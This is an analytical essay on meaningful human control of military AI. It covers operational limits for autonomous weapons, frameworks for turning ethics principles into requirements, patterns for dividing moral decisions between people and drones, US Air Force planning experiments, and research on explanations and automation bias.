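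Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest a similar limit for armed ground robots, which forces might use on open battlefields but not in towns, where civilians are more likely to be present. This limit is harder to apply because farmers work in open fields and refugees cross them. It works only if the robot or a person can tell when conditions have changed, and if the designers have specified what happens next. The surveillance drone also needs a rule for what to do when conditions change. If jamming leaves it unable to measure its height, it could climb, land or turn back, and each choice puts different people at risk.

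They offer this approach as an alternative to banning every autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control. They argue that inspectors can detect an illegal chemical in a weapon but can't detect human control in the same way, because it depends on people and circumstances as well as on the machine. A complete ban might also expose soldiers to gunfire that a robot could have faced for them. They accept, however, that a system's domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban. If a system can do great harm and behaves too unpredictably for people to control, there may be no acceptable way to use it.

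An empty domain is harder to declare than to define, because the organisation responsible may already have paid for the system. Limits of use are also easier to loosen than a treaty. A captain under missile attack near a busy coast has a strong reason to switch on the autonomous mode even if the limits forbid it there. Supporters of a ban can accept everything van Diggelen and colleagues say about context and still doubt that armed forces will keep to the limits under pressure. The Goalkeeper example shows that a navy can set a sensible limit, but it does not record how crews behaved when the limit was inconvenient.

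### Three routes from principle to requirement

Defence ministries often start from principles they have already published. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted a set for AI in 2022. One of them, human-centricity, is too general to program a drone from. Under it, staff must assess a system's effects on people throughout the system's life and make those effects as positive as possible, while taking account of military necessity.

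Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose interpreting AI ethics principles as a court interprets a constitution. Their method is teleological, meaning it looks for the purpose behind the wording. They would give the task to an ethics board that is independent of the ministry, with experts in law, AI and military ethics, and representatives of defence institutions, technology suppliers, civil society and non-governmental organisations. They fear that developers would otherwise pick the interpretation most convenient for them, or that the ministry would leave employees to make moral decisions without the necessary training or resources.

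The board works in three steps:

1. It divides the life of a system into stages and records who is accountable at each stage and which ethical risks can arise there. The example in the paper has six stages, from procurement to retirement.
2. It works out what each principle is meant to protect and derives requirements that a project must meet before it moves to the next stage.
3. It decides which principle takes precedence when two conflict, and under what conditions. For instance, it might tolerate less secrecy from the supplier of a weapon system than from the supplier of logistics software, because a gap in responsibility would do more damage in the weapon.

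Taddeo and colleagues suggest four requirements for human-centricity at the procurement stage: an analysis of ethical risks and how to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis, evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives, and evidence that the supplier is transparent and keeps traceable records. They call these requirements "purely hypothetical" because no board had drawn them up, and they leave verification outside the paper's scope. The method has a clear procedure, but the paper gives no evidence that using it has changed a system.

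The cost-benefit requirement is also flawed because it subjects "possible breaches of rights and values" to a single test of proportionality. A board would have to state separately which rights cannot be traded off. Independence is difficult in this field, as the paper's own case shows. It discloses that UK defence funded the research and that Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board.

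*Kainos and Dstl partner to implement AI ethical principles in Defence* describes practical work with the British principles, in which the software company Kainos and the ministry's science laboratory used ethics and harm workshops to identify risks early in AI projects. This is the supplier's own account, and it treats identifying risks early as a benefit in itself.

The European Defence Agency's white paper recommends value-based engineering, a process standardised as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, rather than a board. By its count, around 80 published strategy papers list desirable attributes for AI, but the lists lack guidance for developers on how to measure a value or what to do when two values conflict. In value-based engineering, the team first describes the system and its use in plain language, and imagines the effects if millions of people were exposed to it. It then identifies and ranks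 the values at stake and turns them into "ethical value requirements", each of which leads to a software function or an organisational measure. The process resembles the values hierarchy, but usefully adds a certified specialist, the Value Lead, who records how each value shaped the design.

The white paper then lists 18 human factors requirements and ten ethical recommendations of its own, most of them without a threshold. One calls for AI systems that all people can use regardless of age or ability, which is sensible for a public website but strange for an armed drone. The working group admits that it lacks suitable indicators for measuring ethical practice. Its members were volunteers from industry, universities and some ministries. Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues note in *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* that EU defence ministries approved the text in December 2024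 without any commitment or obligation for member states.

The European Defence Agency's human factors annex gives a more concrete example, a fictional soldier who flies an explosive drone against armoured vehicles. Jamming may cut her connection at any moment, so the drone can complete the attack by itself. It cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment, and nobody can call it off once the signal is lost. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while the drone is over her own troops and switches it on only when the enemy vehicles are in sight. Before she commits to the attack, a teammate confirms that the vehicles are still far from friendly forces. The annex concludes that people must set the rules for such a weapon beforehand, an approach it calls "human-before-the-loop".

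In the story, most of the limits exist only in the operator's head. A moral operational design domain could build some of them into the drone, for example by blocking the autonomous mode until the drone has crossed a line well beyond friendly positions. The drone also falls short of the white paper's requirement that the interface always make clear who has control during a mission. After the signal fails, the operator receives nothing from the drone and cannot tell whether it is still heading for the target. The annex describes this loss of feedback as a harm, but the story does not show a designer changing the drone because of it.

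The Australian company Athena AI makes software of the same name that recognises signs of surrender, injured people, non-combatants and protected symbols, and warns an operator not to target them. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts then discussed with the developers how software could support the laws of war and what this would look like in code. According to Roberson and colleagues, the result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks that lists the planned response to each, who is responsible and when it will be done, and reviews the table at every project milestone. Some of the project's methods were included in a technical report on ethical AI that the Australian Department of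 Defence (2021) released to improve communication between software engineers, integrators and operators.

This work seems to have influenced the software. Operators can see the estimated probability of blast damage and the system's confidence in a classification. Developers can trace each neural network to its training data and to its results on footage not used in training. Of the three routes, this is the only one with evidence of effects on a working system.

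The evidence comes from interested parties, though. Five of the six people who wrote the article worked for the company or for the defence research centre that helped design the system. The article lists "improved ethical decision making" as a core performance indicator but reports no score for it. It also mentions an independent evaluation by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group but gives no results, and scientists from that organisation had worked with the developers. The obvious experiment would be to give operators the same scenarios with and without the software and count how often they chose a protected person as a target.

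### How the translation fails

A norm can be too vague to change how anyone acts. Taddeo and colleagues cite an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018) in which software engineering students and professional developers responded to short ethical scenarios. Seeing a professional code of ethics first made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The experiment measured only answers to scenarios, so it doesn't prove that principles have no effect inside an organisation, but it gives little reason to expect that circulating them will be enough.

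When the norm is vague, developers still have to write the code, and they may settle a moral question without noticing. Suppose a classifier estimates a 70% probability that a soldier is surrendering. The operator sees a warning if the threshold is 60%, but not if it is 80%, and may then take the lack of a warning as permission to fire. A programmer who chooses 80% because testers complained about false alarms has decided how much risk surrendering soldiers should bear. The threshold belongs in the same record as the drone's altitude, with a reason and the name of someone with the authority to approve it.

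Other requirements fail because they are too vague for a system to violate. One is the European Defence Agency's recommendation that AI systems "should support human agency and human decision-making", which a supplier could claim of almost any product with a screen. Taddeo and colleagues' demand for an analysis of ethical risks has a related weakness, since a supplier can meet it with an excellent report even if the weapon is bad. Before accepting a requirement, designers can try to describe a system that would violate it. If they cannot, the requirement needs rewriting. The rule about making clear who has control passes this check. A team could test it by interrupting operators at random moments in a simulator and asking whether they or the drone is in control, but would still have to decide how many wrong answers to accept.

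## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

Before designers use a simulator to test whether operators know who is controlling a drone, they have to decide who should control it, and for which decisions. Under the strict rule van Diggelen and colleagues propose, described earlier, people make every moral decision, and machines may only carry out moral decisions that people have already made. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, instead divide the work by level, making people responsible for the mission and its high-level decisions, and machines for the tasks that people assign to them. That division is easier to draw, but low-level tasks also raise moral questions. For example, a drone's altitude is a minor technical setting in most operations, yet it determines whether the person watching the screen can recognise the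 residents below.

### How far people can decide in advance

The rule depends on a distinction between making a decision and carrying it out. That distinction becomes less clear in the earlier examples of the torpedo, mine and unmanned vessel.

| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | An attack on this ship, now | How to steer |
| Mine triggered by an acoustic signature | An attack on any ship that sounds like this one | Which ship comes, when, and who is aboard |
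| Unmanned vessel that neutralises threats | Permission to attack threats | What counts as a threat |

Van Diggelen and colleagues add that the rule excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read literally, this would exclude even the torpedo, seemingly the easy case, because its steering affects whether anyone dies. The addition makes sense only if it refers to choices about who or what comes to harm. Even then, a ferry might cross the torpedo's path after launch, and the crew accepts that risk because the time between launch and impact is short.

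An acoustic mine has less freedom than a torpedo, since it only compares one sound with another. But the crew that laid it chose a sound rather than a particular ship. Months later, a vessel with the same engine may be carrying refugees, or the war may be over. No person has decided whether to attack that vessel, and the mine does not make a moral decision in any ordinary sense. Restricting the mine to a small area and a short working life would bring the crew's choice closer to a decision about a particular ship.

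The unmanned vessel is the hardest case because "threat" is a judgement about what somebody intends to do. If the programmers leave the word undefined, the machine has to interpret it. They could replace it with measurable conditions, such as a speed above 30 knots, a course towards the fleet and no reply to two radio calls. The vessel would then only check conditions, as the mine does, and the decision would rest with people, which satisfies the rule. It could still be a bad decision, because a smuggler with a broken radio might meet all the conditions.

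Some systems learn to recognise threats from examples. Van Diggelen and colleagues count choosing those examples as a form of human control too. This control is weak because the people who choose thousands of training images can't foresee which features the software will rely on.

### Patterns for sharing the work

Team design patterns, which Akrum and Heijnen were still examining in 2024, give designers a choice of arrangements for applying the rule. A drone watching a village can illustrate them.

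A drone can do a task alone, such as holding its position in the wind, as long as the task has no moral content and doesn't acquire any. Choosing a route between two points is a technical task over an empty desert, but it becomes a moral one over courtyards where people live. This arrangement can fail without warning because nobody is responsible for noticing that the task has changed.

People can also handle a moral task without the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues reserve such tasks for people because they think machines cannot appreciate a decision's emotional impact. But the person needs enough time and reliable information, and may have neither. Humans were making the decisions in 2015 when US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory,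 blame inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target.

In a joint decision, the machine does part of the analysis, such as predicting the risks of each option or estimating the harm to civilians, and the commander then chooses. The commander must be able to check this analysis and have a real opportunity to reject it. Even someone who resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, usually starts from the options on the screen. If the software doesn't propose waiting until a nearby market closes, for example, the commander may not think of it.

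A person can also monitor the drone and take over when a moral question arises, for instance when civilians come into view. That person must be available, aware of the situation and not surprised by the handover. But someone who has watched an empty road for three hours may be looking away when a family appears. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider constant supervision a dull and time-consuming job that uses the human as a failsafe.

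Monitoring easily produces the moral crumple zones mentioned earlier. Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, took it from the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the organisation and the manufacturer. Suppose an operator is supervising eight armed drones, and one of them hands over a firing decision with four seconds left. The log will record that a human was in control. To find out whether this was true, an investigator would need to know what the screen displayed, what else the operator was doing, and how long people in tests took to understand a similar scene. If they took 20 seconds, the fault lies in the design. Designers can rule out handovers that leave less than the tested time and make the drone climb away instead, but choosing that default is also a moral decision that somebody has to make beforehand.

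With prior instructions, such as the ban on low flight over civilians, a person makes the moral decisions before the mission and leaves the rest of the task to the machine. The person has to foresee the situations that matter, and the drone's sensors have to recognise them. The instruction fails in a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, if an injured resident waved a sheet at the drone from a flooded house, the drone would climb to 80 metres, where its camera might no longer pick out the injury.

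Often several people give a drone its instructions. For example, a planner forbids low flight over civilians, and a briefing officer later orders a close look at every parked vehicle. If a family is sitting beside a van, the drone can't follow both valid orders. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the full set of instructions and decide which order takes precedence. Otherwise, the conflict will emerge during the flight, and each person will blame the other's instruction.

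Armies have procedures for checking that human subordinates have understood their orders. In a confirmation briefing, as Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their part. During the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and in the confusion an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit. Having a drone repeat its orders word for word would not show that it had understood them, but a planner could run all the instructions together in a simulator and see what the drone does.

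A designer can combine prior instructions with a last-moment check, in which a person confirms or cancels the action using the latest information. This requires a working link and a rule for what the machine does if no answer arrives. If silence counts as consent, an enemy can remove the check by jamming the link. The check can also become a formality once everyone expects the answer to be yes. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that this combination may help prevent "sniper's syndrome", the emotional suffering of drone pilots who kill from a distance. They give no evidence for this, and the check might worsen the suffering by bringing the pilot back to the moment of killing.

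A machine can also have just enough moral reasoning to recognise a morally sensitive situation and call a person. This would relieve the bored supervisor, but it relies on the detector being accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone films 1,000 scenes, 20 of which are morally sensitive. If the detector catches 95% of the sensitive scenes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the operator gets 19 justified calls and 49 false alarms, and is not told about one sensitive scene. Recognising that a scene is sensitive also takes some moral judgement, so the pattern fits only loosely with the rule that machines make no moral decisions.

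Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a pattern doesn't guarantee human control. The team or the wider organisation also has to create the right conditions, which researchers don't yet understand well.

### Prior and realtime control

People exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, for instance by writing limits into a mission plan, and realtime control when it arises, for instance by taking over a robot. A planner may have days to consult a lawyer and hear objections, but has to guess who will be in the street. An operator can see who is there but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and using realtime control for late adjustments.

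Realtime control tends to be weakest where armed forces most want autonomous machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons for wanting them. The radio link may fail indoors or because of jamming, a cyberattack or hypersonic missile may be too fast for remote operation, and a swarm may contain more robots than the available people can steer. Planners then have to provide more of the control, and their mistakes spread further than an operator's because a wrong limit misdirects the whole swarm rather than one drone.

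Permissions that expire quickly partly solve this problem, because deciding for the next ten minutes takes less guesswork than deciding for the next month. Van Diggelen and colleagues also expect control to improve as people become familiar with a machine and can predict its responses, though a software update could suddenly undo some of that familiarity.

### What the Air Force measured

Faster planning could, in principle, give commanders more time to deliberate and more recent information. In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 3, six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools for American, Canadian and British operators. The test problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

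According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the machines produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the company behind the 97% tool first adjusted the spreadsheets and converted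 the text so its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The earlier DASH 2 experiment had less favorable results. Machines generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes, but some of the machines' plans would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both descriptions could be correct if people's plans were also flawed. Subtle errors make human control especially difficult because finding them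 takes expertise and time, and the software is meant to save time.

None of the published figures measures moral judgement. The DASH 3 systems took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes, but a plan that handles all of these well could still kill too many civilians. The Air Force has not reported a score for proportionality, and these experiments did not test whether faster planning makes people more or less likely to notice a civilian in danger.

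Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be "the final decision-maker", but also that the available decisions are numerous and come faster and faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two systems generated over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour during a 2025 experiment. A person reviewing them all in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The software also ranked the solutions, and people would presumably look only at those near the top, so the ranking would largely determine which solutions they considered.

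These figures don't measure whether commanders would use the time they save to think or to strike sooner, which is a question of policy. The Air Force ran a follow-up called MASH in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports early results, which again concern speed and the number of options. In a more recent DASH exercise, researchers also collected data on operators' workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Workload is more relevant to human control, since an overloaded operator has little attention left for moral questions.

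### Learning to work as a team

In co-learning, people find out what a machine can do while the machine adapts to them. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a computer simulation of this process. It tracks the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust and workload, and the authority that the person delegates to the AI. In their test case, authority changes according to this formula:

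change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools consider an imaginary cyberattack that would target a coastal city's air-defence network and might also cut off hospital data links. A person and an AI spend an hour assessing whether the attack would be proportionate. In the first half hour, both learn, and trust improves. Trust then collapses, the AI loses authority and the expected military advantage falls sharply. The advantage outweighs civilian harm for only 44% of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as grounds to delay, abandon or revise the attack.

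No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the weights and starting values, so the result mainly illustrates their assumptions, some of which are questionable. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, which makes authority grow at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty rose to 1, presumably its maximum, authority would still grow, at a rate of about 0.02. A commander who wanted the AI to hand back control as soon as the situation became unclear would need a larger weight on uncertainty.

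In the simulation, military advantage also depends partly on the AI's authority, so restraining the AI automatically counts as a military loss. In a proportionality assessment, the commander has to weigh the expected harm and advantage using the information available at the time of the decision, not the share of an hour for which a score is positive.

Maathuis and Cools also summarise a 2025 experiment by Karel van den Bosch, Akrum and others in which people and a robot practised urban search and rescue. Structured co-learning helped people understand the robot better but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. That understanding could still help people control the robot, because they can give it better instructions if they can predict what it will do.

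Madison and colleagues describe a headquarters in which AI could prepare orders and plans with little human oversight, while people kept critical decisions and assessments that require judgement. They expect such a headquarters to need fewer staff, which they think would make human control easier to trace. Fewer people would be responsible, but each would answer for more work they had not done themselves. Madison and colleagues also warn that people who monitor AI can drop "out-of-the-loop" and become unable to intervene effectively.

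Their plan to have software prepare orders with little oversight is harder to reconcile with human control. Under prior control, people settle moral questions by writing the orders, so the plan would weaken control at the stage where people have the most time to think. A commander who signs a finished order has formally made the decision, but may never learn which alternatives the software discarded.

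### Does the word "team" make automation easier to accept?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, object to the idea of the human-machine team. They searched 7,187 documents from US Department of Defense calls for research proposals, issued between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. They argue that a machine has to act partly on its own to count as a teammate, so a programme for better teamwork is also a programme for more autonomy. They add that the word "team" reassures people that humans will stay in control, and conclude that teaming "enables and legitimizes the further automation of weapon systems". They cite a 2022 call from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, that describes trust as key to the adoption of autonomy and lists faster operations among the benefits.

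Defenders of teaming can reply that armed forces want autonomous machines because of jamming, speed and numbers, whether or not anyone calls the machines teammates. Designing a team at least forces engineers to specify which decisions the machine may not make. The limits of use described earlier can also exclude a machine, so the approach doesn't assume that every machine belongs in the team. Critics who reject the idea of a team still need a way to divide the work in systems that armed forces already use.

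This reply works against the claim that teaming causes automation, but less well against the claim that it makes automation look acceptable. DASH, for example, has "human-machine teaming" in its name, but its main published results concern speed and the quality of plans. The evidence from Widder and colleagues is also limited, because calls for proposals describe what an agency hopes to fund, and the researchers present their reading as indicative rather than comprehensive. It cannot show that the word "team" persuaded anyone to approve a weapon. A sceptic could start by asking whether a project has a list of decisions that only people may make. If it doesn't, the word "team" is making automation look acceptable, as Widder and colleagues argue.

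### Machines that reason about morality

The rule of van Diggelen and colleagues excludes artificial moral agents, which are machines that make moral decisions themselves using a computational model of morality. A drone of this kind would decide for itself, without a briefing, how high to fly over a family. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the idea controversial and say the technology is still at an early stage.

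Even so, they don't reject it completely. If all the values in the model came from people, they write, its decisions might count as indirectly human-controlled. For highly capable machines in complex settings, this might be the only feasible form of prior control. This departs considerably from a rule that machines make no moral decisions. Opponents reply that the purpose of meaningful human control is to prevent machines from making moral decisions, and that a machine without grief, fear or regret can only imitate morality.

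A machine's lack of emotion can be an argument for or against letting it make moral decisions. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity, but they have also killed prisoners in revenge. Unlike a machine, a soldier who expects to live with regret or face a court martial has a reason to be careful.

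A stronger objection is that commanders would find such a machine hard to predict. A commander can say before take-off what a drone with a written limit of 80 metres should do near a family. If the drone instead uses a model that has learned to weigh privacy against safety, the commander can only test it on examples and hope that the real situation resembles them. It would also matter whose values the model had learned, since the Australian survey found wide disagreement about human control within a single country.

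ELSA Lab Defence took up a related problem at its conference in Delft in May 2026. In the call for papers, *Designing and Developing Ethically Aligned Military AI Technology* (PhilEvents), the organisers argue that designers cannot depend "solely" on foreseeable situations, fixed rules or "assumptions of human oversight". The argument applies both to prior control, which relies on predictable scenarios and fixed rules, and to realtime control, which relies on human oversight. The organisers want designers to build moral and legal constraints into systems that must adapt to uncertainty, adversaries and time pressure.

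This was a premise for inviting papers rather than a research finding, and Mondai repeats it in the programme without adding evidence. The word "solely" also allows for human involvement. The call covers which override mechanisms a system needs and how people and machines should share authority as an operation changes. Two speakers from the company Emergent Swarm Solutions gave a talk on meaningful human control in counter-drone systems and swarm attacks, where real-time control is especially difficult.

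A machine can follow a programmed constraint without being a moral agent. Software could block every strike on a building marked as a hospital and leave all other choices to people, and the block would still work if the radio link failed. One possible compromise is to let machines block an attack but never start one. However, holding fire is also a moral decision, and it can get people killed. If gunmen are shooting from the hospital roof, a drone that doesn't fire leaves the soldiers below exposed. A commander who wants the drone to hold fire even then has to decide this before the mission, and should tell the soldiers before they set out.

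## Designing explanations that help operators disagree with the machine

When a machine analyses the options and a person chooses, that person is in control only if they can tell good advice from bad. Designers add explanations to help with this, but an explanation can also make people more likely to accept whatever the machine advises, even when it has mistaken a civilian for a fighter. Designers therefore need to know whether people who see an explanation catch more of the machine's mistakes.

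### Who needs an explanation

Suppose a drone's software puts the label "rifle" on a person standing beside a road. At least five people in a military organisation may want to know why. The times in the table are rough guesses for a case like this.

| Person | What they must be able to do with the explanation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Compare the label with the picture and reject it if it looks wrong | Seconds to a few minutes |
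| Commander | Judge whether the evidence is good enough for this decision, or ask for more | Minutes in action, days when planning |
| Legal adviser | Check which facts support an attack and which remain in doubt | Minutes in action, weeks beforehand |
| Investigator | Reconstruct what the software displayed and what people knew | Months |
| Developer | Find the cause of a mistake and correct it | Days to months |

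One explanation can't serve all five audiences. A developer can spend a week studying how a neural network responded to an image, while an operator has time to look at only one spot in it. The legal adviser needs more than a correct label, because carrying a rifle doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, and in some places civilians carry weapons.

If developers have updated the software since an attack, an investigator who runs the old footage through it may get an explanation that the operator never saw. The system therefore has to store the image, the software version and the contents of the screen at the time of the attack.

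### The main forms

| Form | What the operator might see | Cost when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | A coloured patch over the object in the person's hands | Quick to read, but easy to mistake for proof |
| Examples | Three similar training images labelled "rifle" | The operator has to compare several pictures |
| Counterfactual | "With a shorter object, the label would be 'camera'" | The operator has to imagine a different scene |
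| Confidence | "Rifle, 85%" | Very quick to read, but gives no reason to check |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against "rifle", "camera" and "tripod" | The operator has to weigh several possibilities |

Confidence figures are reliable if, for example, about 85% of the labels marked "85%" are right. Developers can check this on test images, but in the field, dust, an unfamiliar uniform or a decoy can make the labels less accurate without changing the confidence shown on the screen.

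Most explanations justify an answer the machine has already given. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the machine instead helps people test their own ideas. In his example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows these to three without recommending one. For each condition the doctor chooses to explore, it lists the findings for and against that diagnosis.

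Miller supports this with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images, and a similar tool might work for drone footage. But Miller intends his method for infrequent decisions with time to explore the options, and he doubts that it will reduce mental effort. The method therefore suits a commander planning a strike better than a gunner who has four seconds to decide. For the gunner, a designer could keep one element of it, showing the strongest evidence against the label first, but this shortened version would need its own test.

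### Automation bias and the arithmetic of reliance

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Explaining a label can help only with errors of commission, because a person the software missed has no label to explain.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, write that people defer to machines because it saves mental effort and lets them share the blame if something goes wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue, but do not show experimentally, that commanders develop judgement by using it, so officers who habitually defer may never acquire it. They want military academies to train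 officers to contest the machine's advice.

A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Making operators suspicious of everything is not a solution, because people also reject good advice. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that under-reliance on AI is more common than over-reliance.

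An illustrative calculation shows what a designer should aim for. A machine advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 85.

| | Accepts right advice | Overrides wrong advice | Right answers out of 100 | Machine errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 95% | 60% | 80.75 + 9 = about 90 | 6 |
| Operator B | 99% | 10% | 84.15 + 1.5 = about 86 | 13.5 |

Operator B agrees with the machine in about 98 cases and Operator A in about 87. Some researchers measure reliance by how often people agree with the machine, one of several measures that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists. Operator B looks like the better teammate by that measure, but adds less than one right answer to the 85 the machine would get alone.

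The team loses 0.85 of a case for each percentage point of right advice that a person rejects, and gains 0.15 of a case for each point of wrong advice that the person overrides. Operator A, who rejects 5% of right advice, must therefore override more than 28% of wrong advice for the team to do better than the machine alone. If the machine were right in 99 of 100 cases, a person who rejected more than about 1% of its right advice could not improve the total.

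But the total counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the machine labels a civilian as a fighter in five of its 15 errors. Operator A would accept about two of these, and Operator B four or five. A commander might prefer Operator A even if both had the same total, because rejecting correct advice often only causes a delay, although sometimes it leaves soldiers exposed to a real attacker.

### Do explanations improve joint performance?

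Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with language-model advice that the researchers had selected to be right 75% of the time. People who also saw a written explanation accepted correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), but that difference could be due to chance.

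Overall accuracy rose because people agreed with the advice more often and most of it was right. There was no sign that the explanations helped people recognise mistakes. All four groups in the experiment were also less accurate, at 62% to 67%, than the machine would have been alone.

Half the participants saw the software's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical specifications. A military system that combines a camera with radar could offer the same breakdown. When the two sources agreed, participants were more likely to accept the advice, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases. When the sources disagreed, the breakdown did not change participants' decisions. Overall, the breakdown reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

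In a real system, disagreement between sensors may well signal a mistake, so the breakdown could be more useful than it was here. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the breakdown only when the sensors conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people when it was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. A drone's interface could prompt the operator to say what the person is holding before it displays the label. That takes extra seconds, and operators may resent it. In experiments Miller describes, measures such as making people decide first slightly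 reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. It also cites a result in which explanations helped by showing where the machine's reasoning differed from the person's.

The evidence on evaluative AI is mixed. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against each answer, but saw no recommendation, were not significantly more accurate than people with other kinds of help or none. They took about 52 seconds per case, versus 41 for those who saw only a recommendation, and 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. The AI was only modestly better than unaided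 people, which left little room for improvement.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the opposite from two experiments. People who saw evidence for several hypotheses were more accurate and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, although they rejected slightly more good advice. According to Kornowicz, its participants had six facts to consider rather than 20, and saw some evidence without asking for it. Evaluative AI may therefore work better when the evidence is short and already on the screen.

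### Two experiments with future officers

Vision AI is software that detects and labels objects in a picture. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether its labels improve decisions about when to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the part of a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person came into view and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee could click to shoot or let the clip finish, and the right decision was to shoot only people who produced a weapon.

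The 24 clips also varied the person's clothing or gender. The researchers added mock labels in the style of Athena AI, the software described earlier. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had a wrong one and a third had none.

The labels made no statistically significant difference. In the first round, 54 trainees decided correctly 77.6% of the time. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The trainees mostly felt sure of their decisions, even when they were wrong.

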